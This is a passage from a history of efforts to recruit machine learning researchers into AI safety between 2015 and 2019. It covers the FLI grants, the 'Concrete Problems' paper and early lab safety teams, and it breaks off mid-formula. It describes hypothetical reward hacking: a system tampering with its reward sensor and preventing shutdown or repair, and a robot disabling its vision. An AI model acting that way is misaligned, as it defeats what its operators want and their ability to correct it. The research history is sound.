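# Recruiting Machine Learning Researchers into AI Safety, 2015–2019

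## The shortage of researchers before 2015

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data rather than follow rules written by a person. Between 2015 and 2019, a few funders, laboratories and nonprofits tried to draw people with machine learning skills into AI safety, which is research meant to keep AI systems from causing harm their builders did not intend. The term then covered both everyday reliability, such as whether a vision system copes with pictures unlike those it trained on, and catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers a large part of humanity. AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its operators intend. Most machine learning researchers worked instead on capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable.

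Before 2015, very few researchers worked on AI safety. Funders hoped to change this through field-building, which means spending money or time to enlarge and improve a research community rather than to get one particular result. They spent money on research grants, new laboratory teams, PhD fellowships, workshops, career advice and residencies (paid training posts at AI laboratories, usually lasting six to twelve months, for people new to machine learning research).

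### Who worked on AI safety in 2014

Two institutes did almost all of the work on AI safety before 2015. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, grew out of an institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, according to Burden's history, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023). *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for AI Impacts, used budgets to put the two institutes' combined spending on AI safety in 2014 at $1.75 million. The post counts only organisations that worked explicitly on the danger from superintelligent machines, and for those with other interests, such as FHI, it counts only the estimated share spent on AI. It leaves out computer scientists who studied subjects such as software verification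 for reasons unrelated to that danger.

The number of researchers is harder to establish than the amount of funding. The closest to a direct count is in MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2*, a 2015 appeal to donors, which describes what the institute had done "with a three-person research team". MIRI had hired two new research fellows during the previous year (*2014 review*, 2015). FHI mostly studied what AI Impacts calls macrostrategy, the large choices facing humanity, and did limited technical work. When Thornhill visited FHI for the *Financial Times* in 2016, he met a dozen or so mathematicians, philosophers, computer scientists and engineers, who also considered meteor strikes and nuclear winter (*Artificial intelligence*, 2016).

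Spending provides a rough check on these numbers. In 2016 MIRI had a budget of $1.75 million and ended the year with seven research fellows. The whole field spent the same amount in 2014, enough to pay for about seven full-time researchers, including philosophers, at MIRI's 2016 costs. Probably fewer than ten people were therefore doing technical AI safety research full time in 2014. A few academics spent part of their time on it, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook.

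Other organisations existed mainly in name or focused on public outreach. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) proposed leaving most outreach to FHI, Russell and two new organisations, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute near Boston, while MIRI concentrated on technical research. Few others were doing such research. According to the blog post *The AI Safety Landscape* (2016), Yudkowsky complained in 2014, "somewhat plausibly", that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on the risks AI posed to human survival.

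Hardly any of these people came from machine learning. MIRI's programme, later known as agent foundations, was a mathematical study of how an idealised reasoning agent should decide and learn. Open Philanthropy's August 2015 survey, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the programme drew on formal logic and philosophy more than most machine learning research did. (Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, became the largest funder of AI safety in this period.) MIRI's programme used these tools because Bostrom and Yudkowsky reasoned about superintelligence in general, as a rational agent that maximises some quantity, which does not require knowing how to train a neural network. Burden notes that Bostrom deliberately left open how anyone would build a superintelligence. Even in early 2015, when Bostrom (2015) called in *A Difficult Topic* for "top minds"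 to enter the field early so that they would be in place later, the talents he listed were mathematics, theoretical computer science and "maybe philosophy".

### How a machine learning career ran

Machine learning was changing fast. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won the leading image-recognition contest with a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many layers of simple units. David Krueger, now a machine learning professor in Montreal, took Hinton's online course late that year and began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013. He recalls in his memoir, *Diary of a doomer*, that only a handful of groups were then working on deep learning, the training of such networks, and that places became much harder to get soon afterwards.

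The usual way into machine learning research was a PhD. A professor admitted a student, often paid the student's stipend from research grants, and over about five years helped choose the problems and write the papers. The papers that mattered most for a research career went to a few annual conferences, especially NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, now NeurIPS) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), where anonymous reviewers rejected most submissions. A student with accepted papers could get summer internships at company laboratories, and after the PhD chose between a university post and a job in industry. Companies also employed research engineers, often without PhDs, to implement, debug and run experiments.

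Researchers were increasingly choosing industry. Hinton had just left for Google when Krueger arrived in Montreal, and Yann LeCun, another founder of deep learning, was about to leave for Facebook. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In 2016 Thornhill put the annual salary of a post-doctoral AI specialist in Silicon Valley at about $400,000, without giving a source. AI Impacts assumed only $300,000 for the full yearly cost of an industry safety researcher, including computing, and called its figure very loose. The two figures cannot both be typical. By either one, industry far outbid nonprofits. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in all of 2014, enough to pay about three specialists at Thornhill's rate with nothing left for other expenses.

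Doctoral students live on stipends, so a modest funder could hope to support one even when it could not afford to hire a graduate. But a student also needed a supervisor who would accept AI safety as a topic, and most supervisors in deep learning thought it a distraction. One of Krueger's supervisors was Yoshua Bengio, a leading figure in deep learning, who at the time attributed the worry to people reading too much science fiction. Bengio argued with Krueger about it at length on the laboratory's mailing list and softened his view fairly soon, though he still thought other problems were more pressing.

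The topic also had to yield papers that NIPS or ICML reviewers would recognise as machine learning, and the prospects for this were better than the existing work suggested. Open Philanthropy had two technical advisers from the field, Dario Amodei, then at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory, and Jacob Steinhardt, a PhD student at Stanford. In the 2015 survey they proposed problems such as getting a system to detect when its predictions are unreliable, keeping its performance steady when conditions change, and having it learn people's values instead of relying on hand-written goals. Any student in the field could have worked on the first two without having an opinion about superintelligence.

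One example shows how a distant worry could become a technical problem. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. DeepMind's Atari player received the game score as its reward and learned which controller moves raised it. A far more capable system might act in the real world and receive its reward through a sensor. It could then score best by tampering with the sensor so that it always reports the maximum, and by preventing anyone from switching the system off or repairing it. This would maximise the reward without doing what anyone wanted. The behaviour might appear only once the system was sophisticated enough to find it, so earlier tests would not reveal it. The research task is to design a learner that pursues the real goal even when the reward measures it imperfectly.

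Finally, a recruit had to be willing to face colleagues' disapproval. When a labmate in Montreal asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and the others at the table looked at him as if he were crazy. He later told Canadian parliamentarians that extinction risk had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. These are the recollections of one man who has spent a decade campaigning on the issue, but the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gave a similar warning at the time. *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) told its readers that the work carried "some professional risk" because the wider academic community did not yet respect it, though people who left could fall back on jobs in the technology industry.

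### Two groups to recruit from

A recruiter could look to two groups, which had few members in common. Mainstream ML researchers had trained and published in machine learning but had not entered the field out of concern about catastrophic risk. The other group was people who already worried about advanced AI, most of whom could not do machine learning research.

The best-known mainstream researchers publicly dismissed the danger of AI. Krueger recalls in the second part of *Diary of a doomer* that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all played it down, and that Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell had been speaking out since 2013, but Krueger's colleagues dismissed him because they associated him with "good old-fashioned AI", the methods that machine learning had displaced. But *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post,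 answered press articles quoting Ng and LeCun with a list of eminent professors and industry scientists who had voiced concern.

Interviews by Open Philanthropy are better evidence of what ordinary researchers thought than rival lists of famous names. In early 2016 its staff asked 35 AI and machine learning researchers for a conversation, deliberately seeking out sceptics, and 25 agreed. About three-quarters of those were tenure-track academics or senior people at company laboratories. Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky reported in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post with the same title as the earlier survey, that most had not spent significant time on the question. To the extent that they had views, they were generally supportive. The sample probably overstates support, because a few high-profile people whom the staff expected to be hostile declined to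 talk, and those who did talk knew they were speaking to a possible funder. But Krueger also found, on arriving in Montreal, that most experts had not really thought about the question. He had expected them either to have good reasons not to worry or to look forward to humanity's replacement.

The people worried about AI risk came largely from two overlapping groups. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the best ways to do good, and many of its members came to see AI risk as a high priority. The rationality community was the network around the website LessWrong, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran reasoning workshops and helped MIRI recruit. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger audience. By December 2015, the EA organisation 80,000 Hours was reporting that many of the people it coached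 wanted to do AI safety research, and that some organisations found researchers harder to find than money.

People who wanted to do technical work also needed academic training. 80,000 Hours advised that they should have a degree from, or realistically expect to do well in, a top-20 PhD or master's programme in computer science or mathematics. Krueger needed years of training. He had studied at Reed College, which had no computer science department at the time, and was giving up on a career in music when he found Hinton's course. He learned basic programming during his master's and was only starting a doctorate around 2016. As far as he knows, he was the second person to enter AI largely because he feared human extinction.

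Mainstream machine learning researchers could start work on a safety problem almost immediately, but recruiters would have to give them a reason to. Philosophy graduates who were already worried about AI would need recruiters to provide years of training.

### Why Open Philanthropy entered the field

Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability (whether useful work is possible). Karnofsky based his case for importance on the prospect of transformative AI, which he defined as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years, by 2036. He claimed only "moderate robustness" for that estimate, and high robustness for a chance of at least 1%. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, written later for the same organisation, Alexander Berger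 and Emily Oehlsen recall that the 10% estimate felt very bold at the time and say that it now looks accurate or even conservative.

The estimate covered the arrival of the technology, not the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm. He worried about deliberate misuse and about accidents in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal, though his rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall. He argued from expected value that a modest probability of an enormous loss can outweigh a likelier but smaller harm.

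The argument from neglect rested on the state of the field in 2014. The 2015 survey had found that these problems received very little attention from dedicated researchers, and that very little of that attention came from people with substantial machine learning expertise. Karnofsky added that the culture and institutions of AI research gave people little incentive to work on the problems, and that he knew of no large private funder focused on them apart from Elon Musk, who was by then putting his effort into the new laboratory OpenAI. He also thought the argument was weakened because well-funded laboratories had expressed interest and might do everything worthwhile without a philanthropist's help.

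His main doubt had long been about tractability. He expected the methods behind transformative AI to differ so much from current ones that early technical work would be useless. Two considerations weakened this doubt. If transformative AI had a real chance of arriving within 20 years, the objection was much weaker in that scenario, which was the one that mattered most. Conversations with researchers had also persuaded him that some problems were worth studying whatever the date. Open Philanthropy had also considered whether an early start might be redundant because other people would do the important work later, once the risks were easier to understand. The staff answered that a mature research effort might take years to grow and might need to exist well before the technology did.

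That answer is an argument for recruiting. Karnofsky wrote that much of the near-term goal was to increase the number of people thinking about the risks, "particularly people with strong relevant technical backgrounds", and that this could be worthwhile even if the first research projects were not. It would be worthwhile only if those people stayed in the field and what they had learned still applied to the systems that were eventually built.

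He also thought that loud warnings might bring on premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the whole subject, and that a research agenda leading researchers had not endorsed might discredit it. He therefore wanted prominent machine learning researchers in leading roles, and planned to fund academic centres and individual researchers as well as fellowships for newcomers. There was little to fund straight away, and he expected the work to take more staff time than money at first. Musk had already moved faster, giving the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants after a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

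## The 2015 open letter and the first research grants

Musk's gift grew out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI was founded in 2014 and relied almost entirely on volunteers. Its president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both FLI and Skype, paid for the conference. It led to an open letter that thousands of people signed, and to the first formal competition for AI safety research grants.

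### Four days in Puerto Rico

Seventy-nine people took part, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The organising committee included DeepMind's three founders, Google's research director Peter Norvig, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and several professors, Russell among them.

The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gave as much time to ordinary problems as to exotic ones. Economists spoke about workers who might lose their jobs to machines, and lawyers about who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone. Other sessions covered when people would build AI with human-level abilities, and whether an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve their own design and quickly surpass people, was science or fiction. Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, spoke in the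 intelligence explosion session, and Yudkowsky and Shane Legg of DeepMind sat on its panel.

The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could repeat a remark without the speaker's permission. On both full days they set aside more than two hours after lunch for small discussions on the beach. If extinction was as taboo as Krueger remembers, the privacy probably made it easier for company researchers to talk about it.

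Deep learning had a modest presence. The group photograph shows Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, and several people from DeepMind, but not Hinton, Bengio or LeCun. It also shows Steinhardt; Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley; and Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy, who would soon read grant applications.

### What the open letter asked for

More than 70 people had signed the letter by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. They included DeepMind's founders and Horvitz as well as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The count later reached 11,251. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists Hinton, Bengio and LeCun among the prominent signatories.

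The four-paragraph letter asks for little. It says that AI is progressing steadily and that even small improvements have become worth large sums, which attracts more investment. It recommends more research on making increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It calls the dangers "potential pitfalls" and does not use the words "risk", "safety" or "superintelligence".

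A longer document with the same title accompanied the letter and set out the research. In its published version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the work into a short-term and a long-term half. The short-term half covered economics, law and ethics, and four kinds of computer science:

- verification, or proving that a system meets its formal specification;
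- validity, or making sure that a system which meets the specification also behaves acceptably;
- security against deliberate manipulation;
- control, or keeping people able to correct a system once it is running.

The example for validity is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again, which satisfies its specification but leaves the floor dirty.

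The long-term half applied the same four headings to machines that surpass people at most mental tasks. Under validity, Russell and colleagues proposed that such machines might learn human values by observing behaviour, because nobody could write those values down in full. Under control, they proposed research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals. They did not claim such machines were likely soon, but compared the research to home insurance, which is worth a modest payment if the chance of a fire is not negligible.

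The letter's range was wide enough that a specialist in software verification could sign for the sake of self-driving cars and Bostrom for the sake of humanity's survival. The signatures of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who by Krueger's account were playing down the danger at the time, therefore show that they thought the research worthwhile, not that any of them expected a catastrophe. Musk read more into the letter than it stated. When he announced his gift, he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (quoted in Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). People later disputed whether such broad wording helped the field.

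### From 300 applications to 37 awards

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened the competition on 22 January to award about $6 million of Musk's $10 million. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years, and larger sums for a centre on AI policy. Proposals had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable. FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable, which could include near-term problems whose solutions were a first step towards solving longer-term ones. Applicants did not need to have published on the subject, because FLI wanted to encourage researchers to enter areas new to them.

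Applicants sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV by 1 March. Reviewers chose some applicants to write full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts assessed the proposals, a panel ranked them in late June, and FLI announced the winners on 1 July, a little over five months after the competition opened.

Lempel read the first-round applications for Open Philanthropy, with help from Amodei, and concluded that with only $6 million, the panel would have to reject several promising proposals. FLI also had to spend Musk's money evenly, $2 million in each of three years, so any project that lasted only one or two years would leave part of the later years' money unused. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which paid for more projects and made room for short ones. It also persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period. Its staff worried that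 talented academics who were rejected on their first attempt might lose interest in AI safety.

Nearly 300 applicants competed and 37 won, a success rate of about 12%. Applicants requested $105 million and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded about $7 million, an even smaller share. FLI's published totals differ, from $7.1 million in the annual report to $6.5 million in a later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The individual awards listed in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. The average award was about $181,000, raised considerably by one award of $1.5 million, and the median was $125,000.

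These were small sums for machine learning. AI Impacts assumed that a safety researcher in industry cost $300,000 a year, and at that rate the average grant would have paid for about seven months of one person's work. At a university, it could pay part of a student's or postdoctoral researcher's salary, and FLI let universities take no more than 15% for overhead. Reviewers advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, although the call for proposals had given that figure as the usual minimum. Ten of the 32 project grants were below it.

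### What the 37 teams proposed

The table sorts the awards by subject, based on the project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. A project counts as long-term risk if its summary presents it as preparation for AI that matches or surpasses people in general ability, or if it tries to have machines learn what people value, which Russell and colleagues classed as a long-term topic. Of the rest, a project counts as near-term reliability if it would produce a computing method, and as law, economics and ethics if it would produce rules, policy or analysis. Two projects that would only train students have their own row.

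| Subject | Projects | Total awarded | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risk | 14 | $3.07 million | 46% |
| Near-term reliability | 14 | $2.54 million | 38% |
| Law, economics and ethics | 7 | $0.90 million | 13% |
| Training students | 2 | $0.20 million | 3% |

Three of the 14 long-term projects are borderline, and would count as near-term reliability if the rule required an explicit mention of machines as able as people. About half of the long-term money went to Bostrom, who received $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy. The other 13 long-term projects received an average of about $120,000, compared with $181,000 for the near-term reliability projects.

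Russell received the largest project grant, $342,727, to study how a machine could work out what people want by watching them. People have limited abilities, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to their wishes. For example, a machine should not infer from humanity's failure to cure cancer that people do not want a cure. Christiano received $50,000 to study a different approach, in which a system would act as its operator would have directed if consulted, so the operator would not have to approve every decision. For this to be safe, the system must predict the operator correctly, and the operator must be able to judge matters too complex to understand without help.

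Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000 to continue the institute's mathematical work, including simplified models of a corrigible agent. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the main association of AI researchers, received $200,000 for algorithms that detect when a situation is unlike anything their designers foresaw. Such a system would first rule out unsafe actions, asking people for help where necessary, and then look for the most rewarding of the rest. Peter Asaro of the New School in New York received $116,974 to write a book on legal liability for harm that autonomous machines cause. Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, used Asaro's project to introduce the programme to readers of *Fortune*, asking who gets the ticket if a robot runs a red light.

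Few of the projects dealt with deep learning, which was then transforming AI, and only two of the 37 summaries mention it. Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech proposed to predict when a deep image-recognition network is about to make a mistake. Kaj Sotala, who received the smallest award, $20,000, proposed to test whether deep networks could learn moral concepts. Open Philanthropy also noticed how few projects involved deep learning. Some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between the two rounds, and its staff suspected that having to write a long application for a small grant had put people off.

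Even less money went directly to recruiting. FLI had expected to spend about 15% of the money on education, but its four conference and education grants came to less than 7%, and only two of them were for training future researchers. Anna Salamon of CFAR received $111,757, mainly for a workshop on reasoning skills for 45 promising AI students, and Steinhardt received $88,050 for a summer programme for exceptionally gifted high-school students.

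### Whether the money changed anyone's work

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) knew that researchers might rename what they were already doing. *An International Request for Proposals*, its page of answers for applicants, includes a hypothetical question about whether to "repackage" a mainstream research programme. FLI called this "fishing for money" and warned that it would not fund such a proposal, or renew one funded by mistake. It added in its call for proposals that projects well suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for government agencies or company laboratories.

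Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the grant winners would have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most would have. Its account is not neutral. FLI's staff reviewed it before publication. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the version from GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped create Open Philanthropy, discloses that one applicant was a paid adviser and that several others had social ties to the staff. The account's praise for the proposals is therefore somewhat less credible. Its admission that some grants may have been unnecessary is easier to believe, since it weakened the case for Open Philanthropy's own spending.

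Several proposals continued existing work. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon received $200,000 to extend KeYmaera, a verification tool he had built that had already been used to check an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Russell had co-written a paper in 2000 on inferring goals from behaviour. Dietterich, however, said in FLI's own press release that his grant would "launch work" on situations that designers had not anticipated. The grants' effect is clearest for the smallest organisations. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI would together keep one part-time researcher employed until September 2016.

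Much of the money also went to people who were already convinced that AI safety mattered. MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Bostrom's new centre together received $1.92 million, nearly two-thirds of the money awarded for long-term risk. Thirteen of the 37 recipients appear in the Puerto Rico photograph, and their awards make up half the total. The other 24, most of whom worked at universities, are better evidence that the competition reached new people.

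The recipients who became most prominent in AI safety were all interested in it before they applied. Russell opened an AI safety research centre at Berkeley in 2016, Christiano went on to lead safety research at OpenAI, and Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley whose group works on the subject. All three had been in Puerto Rico before the competition existed, so the grants did not recruit them, though they may have helped. The commitment was much lighter for a professor like Platzer, who had an established programme and many other possible funders. He had to report once a year, and recipients had no obligation to stay in the field after the last grant ended in August 2018.

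## Safety teams at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind, 2016–2018

Grants from the Future of Life Institute paid for part of a researcher's time for up to three years. In 2016, leading AI laboratories began to offer full salaries for the same kind of work. OpenAI, a San Francisco nonprofit founded in December 2015 by Musk, Sam Altman and others, and DeepMind in London both built safety teams. Google Brain, Google's original machine learning research group, employed people who worked on safety problems but had no safety team. Before any of these laboratories had more than a handful of safety staff, researchers from two of them helped write a list of problems for future colleagues to work on.

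### A list of problems for newcomers

Six people wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which appeared in June 2016. Dario Amodei, who had moved from Baidu to Google Brain, led the work with his colleague Chris Olah. Dan Mané also worked at Google Brain, and John Schulman worked at OpenAI. Jacob Steinhardt was still at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley, supported by his Future of Life Institute grant.

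Amodei explained his reasons a year later in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). He had followed the AI safety community for some time and found its work too abstract to act on. Its members discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, in terms of utility functions and incentives, with many unstated assumptions. Machine learning researchers mostly thought that AI safety was about machines turning on their creators. Those who knew better worried that talking about safety would encourage that fear. Amodei thought this "a silly state of affairs", because anyone could study how to make systems more reliable without mentioning a robot uprising.

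Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, therefore wrote about accidents, which they defined as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Avoiding negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and its objective does not mention vases.
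- **Avoiding reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object it finds.
- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- **Robustness to distributional shift.** It learns habits in an office that would be dangerous on a factory floor.

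Side effects and reward hacking come from giving a system the wrong objective. Oversight becomes a problem when designers can recognise good behaviour but do not have the resources to check it often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even when the objective is right, because the system is still learning or has learned from unsuitable data.

The robot that disables its vision is a smaller version of the machine that tampers with its reward sensor, and is harder to dismiss as science fiction. Amodei and colleagues chose the smaller scale deliberately. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that scenarios about superintelligence could lead to imprecise speculation. They mentioned FHI and MIRI near the end, under the heading "Futurist Community", and distinguished their own experimental approach from MIRI's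 more philosophical one. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), which announced the paper on Google's research blog, made the same contrast, calling most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

They were still concerned about the long term. Amodei told Wiblin that he had looked for problems with both a near-term and a long-term version. For example, Google's photo-captioning software had labelled a black person as a gorilla, partly because most of the people in its training pictures were white. An AGI trained in a simulation might similarly break things when it first acted in the real world. He thought that if researchers worked on the near-term version and updated their methods as systems improved, they would not have to choose between short-term and long-term safety. He admitted that very powerful systems would almost certainly have problems of their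 own that the list did not cover.

The paper's most useful feature for recruiting was the set of experiments that Amodei and colleagues proposed for each problem, which gave readers a next step. One was to train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that it could estimate its own reliability on noisy or accented speech. Amodei knew this failure well from his work at Baidu, where a network trained on 10,000 hours of American speech did terribly on British or Indian accents. A student could take such an experiment to a sceptical supervisor and cite the earlier machine learning research that the paper reviewed. OpenAI openly stated its hope that the problems would "inspire more people to work on A.I. safety research", at OpenAI or elsewhere (quoted in Petras 2016, *Breaking Down Problems with A.I. Safety*, a message to an engineering mailing list).

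The warmest early praise for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came from people who already supported AI safety research. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who had commented on a draft, called it a milestone in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (2016). MIRI's newsletter called it "a very promising new AI safety research agenda". Karnofsky, in a 2016 post with the same title as the paper, recommended it to anyone who wondered whether useful work was possible, and disclosed that four of its six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. The paper's later use is better evidence of its influence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls its list of problems "a commonly cited taxonomy", though it also uses real cases to look for causes of failure that the list missed. But citations do not show how many readers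 changed their research. In July 2017 Amodei said that many of his colleagues at OpenAI still doubted that concrete safety work was possible yet.

### The first safety staff

Amodei joined OpenAI in July 2016, about a month after the paper came out, and OpenAI announced his arrival in *Team update August*. He had a PhD in physics from Princeton, where he built models of the brain. He had moved to AI in his late twenties because he thought building intelligence had become a better way to understand it. He told Wiblin that he chose OpenAI for its talented researchers and because he could think about safety alongside people doing AI research.

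Christiano was the second member. OpenAI's *Team update* from 2016 introduced him as a Berkeley PhD student who wrote about AI safety. He started as an intern and had become a full-time employee by January 2017, when, according to a later *Team update*, OpenAI had 45 people. The team therefore took shape between July 2016 and January 2017, under Amodei's leadership. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), Christiano was at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led its alignment research.

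In July 2017 the team still had only those two members, in a laboratory of about 55 people, and a third was due to join within weeks. By November 2018 it had about six members, and a couple more were about to join. *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is an interview with one of the six, Daniel Ziegler, who had recently left a Stanford PhD to become the team's first research engineer. Other members included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on using neural networks to prove theorems, and Josh Achiam.

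It is less clear when DeepMind's safety group formed. DeepMind researchers were doing safety work by June 2016, when Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI were about to present a joint paper, according to Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016). They had studied how people could repeatedly interrupt a reinforcement learning system without the interruptions affecting what it learned to do. When Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega joined the safety group together, Business Insider could not establish when it had formed, and DeepMind did not immediately reply to the publication's questions. The three had joined by June 2017, when Leike published a paper as a DeepMind employee.

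Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who had sat on the superintelligence panel in Puerto Rico, led the safety work, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. He also spent much of his time on hiring for the company, which had about 400 people. A co-founder's support probably gave the safety team more standing than its size alone would have. The team's size in 2018 is uncertain, but six people can be linked to DeepMind's safety research by mid-2017: Legg, Orseau, Krakovna, Leike, Ortega and Miljan Martic. By late 2018 the company had at least two safety groups, one working on AGI safety and another on making present-day networks robust. The safety researchers also had their own blog, which Krakovna announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018), posted under her user name, Vika.

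Most of these first recruits had cared about AI safety before a laboratory hired them. Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy, Christiano had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and Leike was a research associate at FHI. Krakovna had encountered the rationality community while studying for a statistics PhD at Harvard. In a Future of Life Institute profile, she recalled that organising the institute's events introduced her to AI researchers and steered her thesis towards machine learning. Business Insider mentions earlier ties to safety organisations for two of the three new DeepMind researchers, but not for Ortega, who had a machine learning PhD from Cambridge. The laboratories at first hired the few people who already had both the concern and the technical skill. A salaried post let them work on safety full time without leaving machine learning.

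### Safety research without a team at Google Brain

OpenAI and DeepMind both aimed to build AGI, which gave them a reason to hire people to make it safe. Google Brain did not have that goal. Amodei described it as more decentralised than the other two, with a wider set of topics. Its staff did basic research on any use machine learning might have, including translation, and some chose questions that OpenAI would have called safety.

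Catherine Olsson left a PhD in computational neuroscience to join OpenAI as a software engineer in 2016, and later moved to Google Brain. Speaking to Wiblin and Harris alongside Ziegler, she said that, counting only people who called their work AI safety, "there's really not much happening at Google Brain". Under a broader definition, there was plenty. Olah worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Olsson's own team studied adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network misidentify them. Other researchers worked on fairness and privacy, and some of the teams generating music and art were looking into how to use people's preferences.

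Recruits could also get into safety work without joining a safety team. Around the end of 2018, Olsson observed that she kept meeting fairly junior researchers in industry who worked on safety-relevant topics and cared about the long term but did not belong to a safety team. She concluded, based on the people she knew, that someone who could get any research job at Google Brain or DeepMind could probably work their way towards suitable mentors and projects. But she warned Wiblin and Harris that it was easy to do something that "just rhymes with" the problems one cares about without contributing to them. Recruits at Google Brain had no safety team leader to help them tell the difference.

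Amodei and Olah, who led the work on *Concrete Problems*, also left Google Brain for OpenAI, Amodei in 2016 and Olah in late 2018. Their moves suggest that freedom to choose safety topics was not always enough to keep researchers who could join a team devoted to safety.

### Learning from human preferences

Amodei and Christiano needed to show doubtful colleagues that the problems on their list could lead to publishable research. In June 2017 they did so with DeepMind in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which addressed a difficulty behind both reward hacking and scalable oversight. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can write a formula for one that captures what people want. A program can easily check whether a chess game is won, but not whether an assistant has been helpful.

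They had the system learn the reward from people's choices. The method repeats three steps:

1. A reinforcement learning agent acts, at first more or less randomly, and the software selects pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network called the reward predictor learns to assign rewards that would explain the person's choices, and the agent then learns to maximise those predicted rewards.

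The agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so the person keeps seeing new clips and the predictor keeps improving. Christiano and colleagues linked rewards to choices with a standard statistical model of comparisons. If R(A) and R(B) are the total predicted rewards in clips A and B, the probability that the person prefers A is

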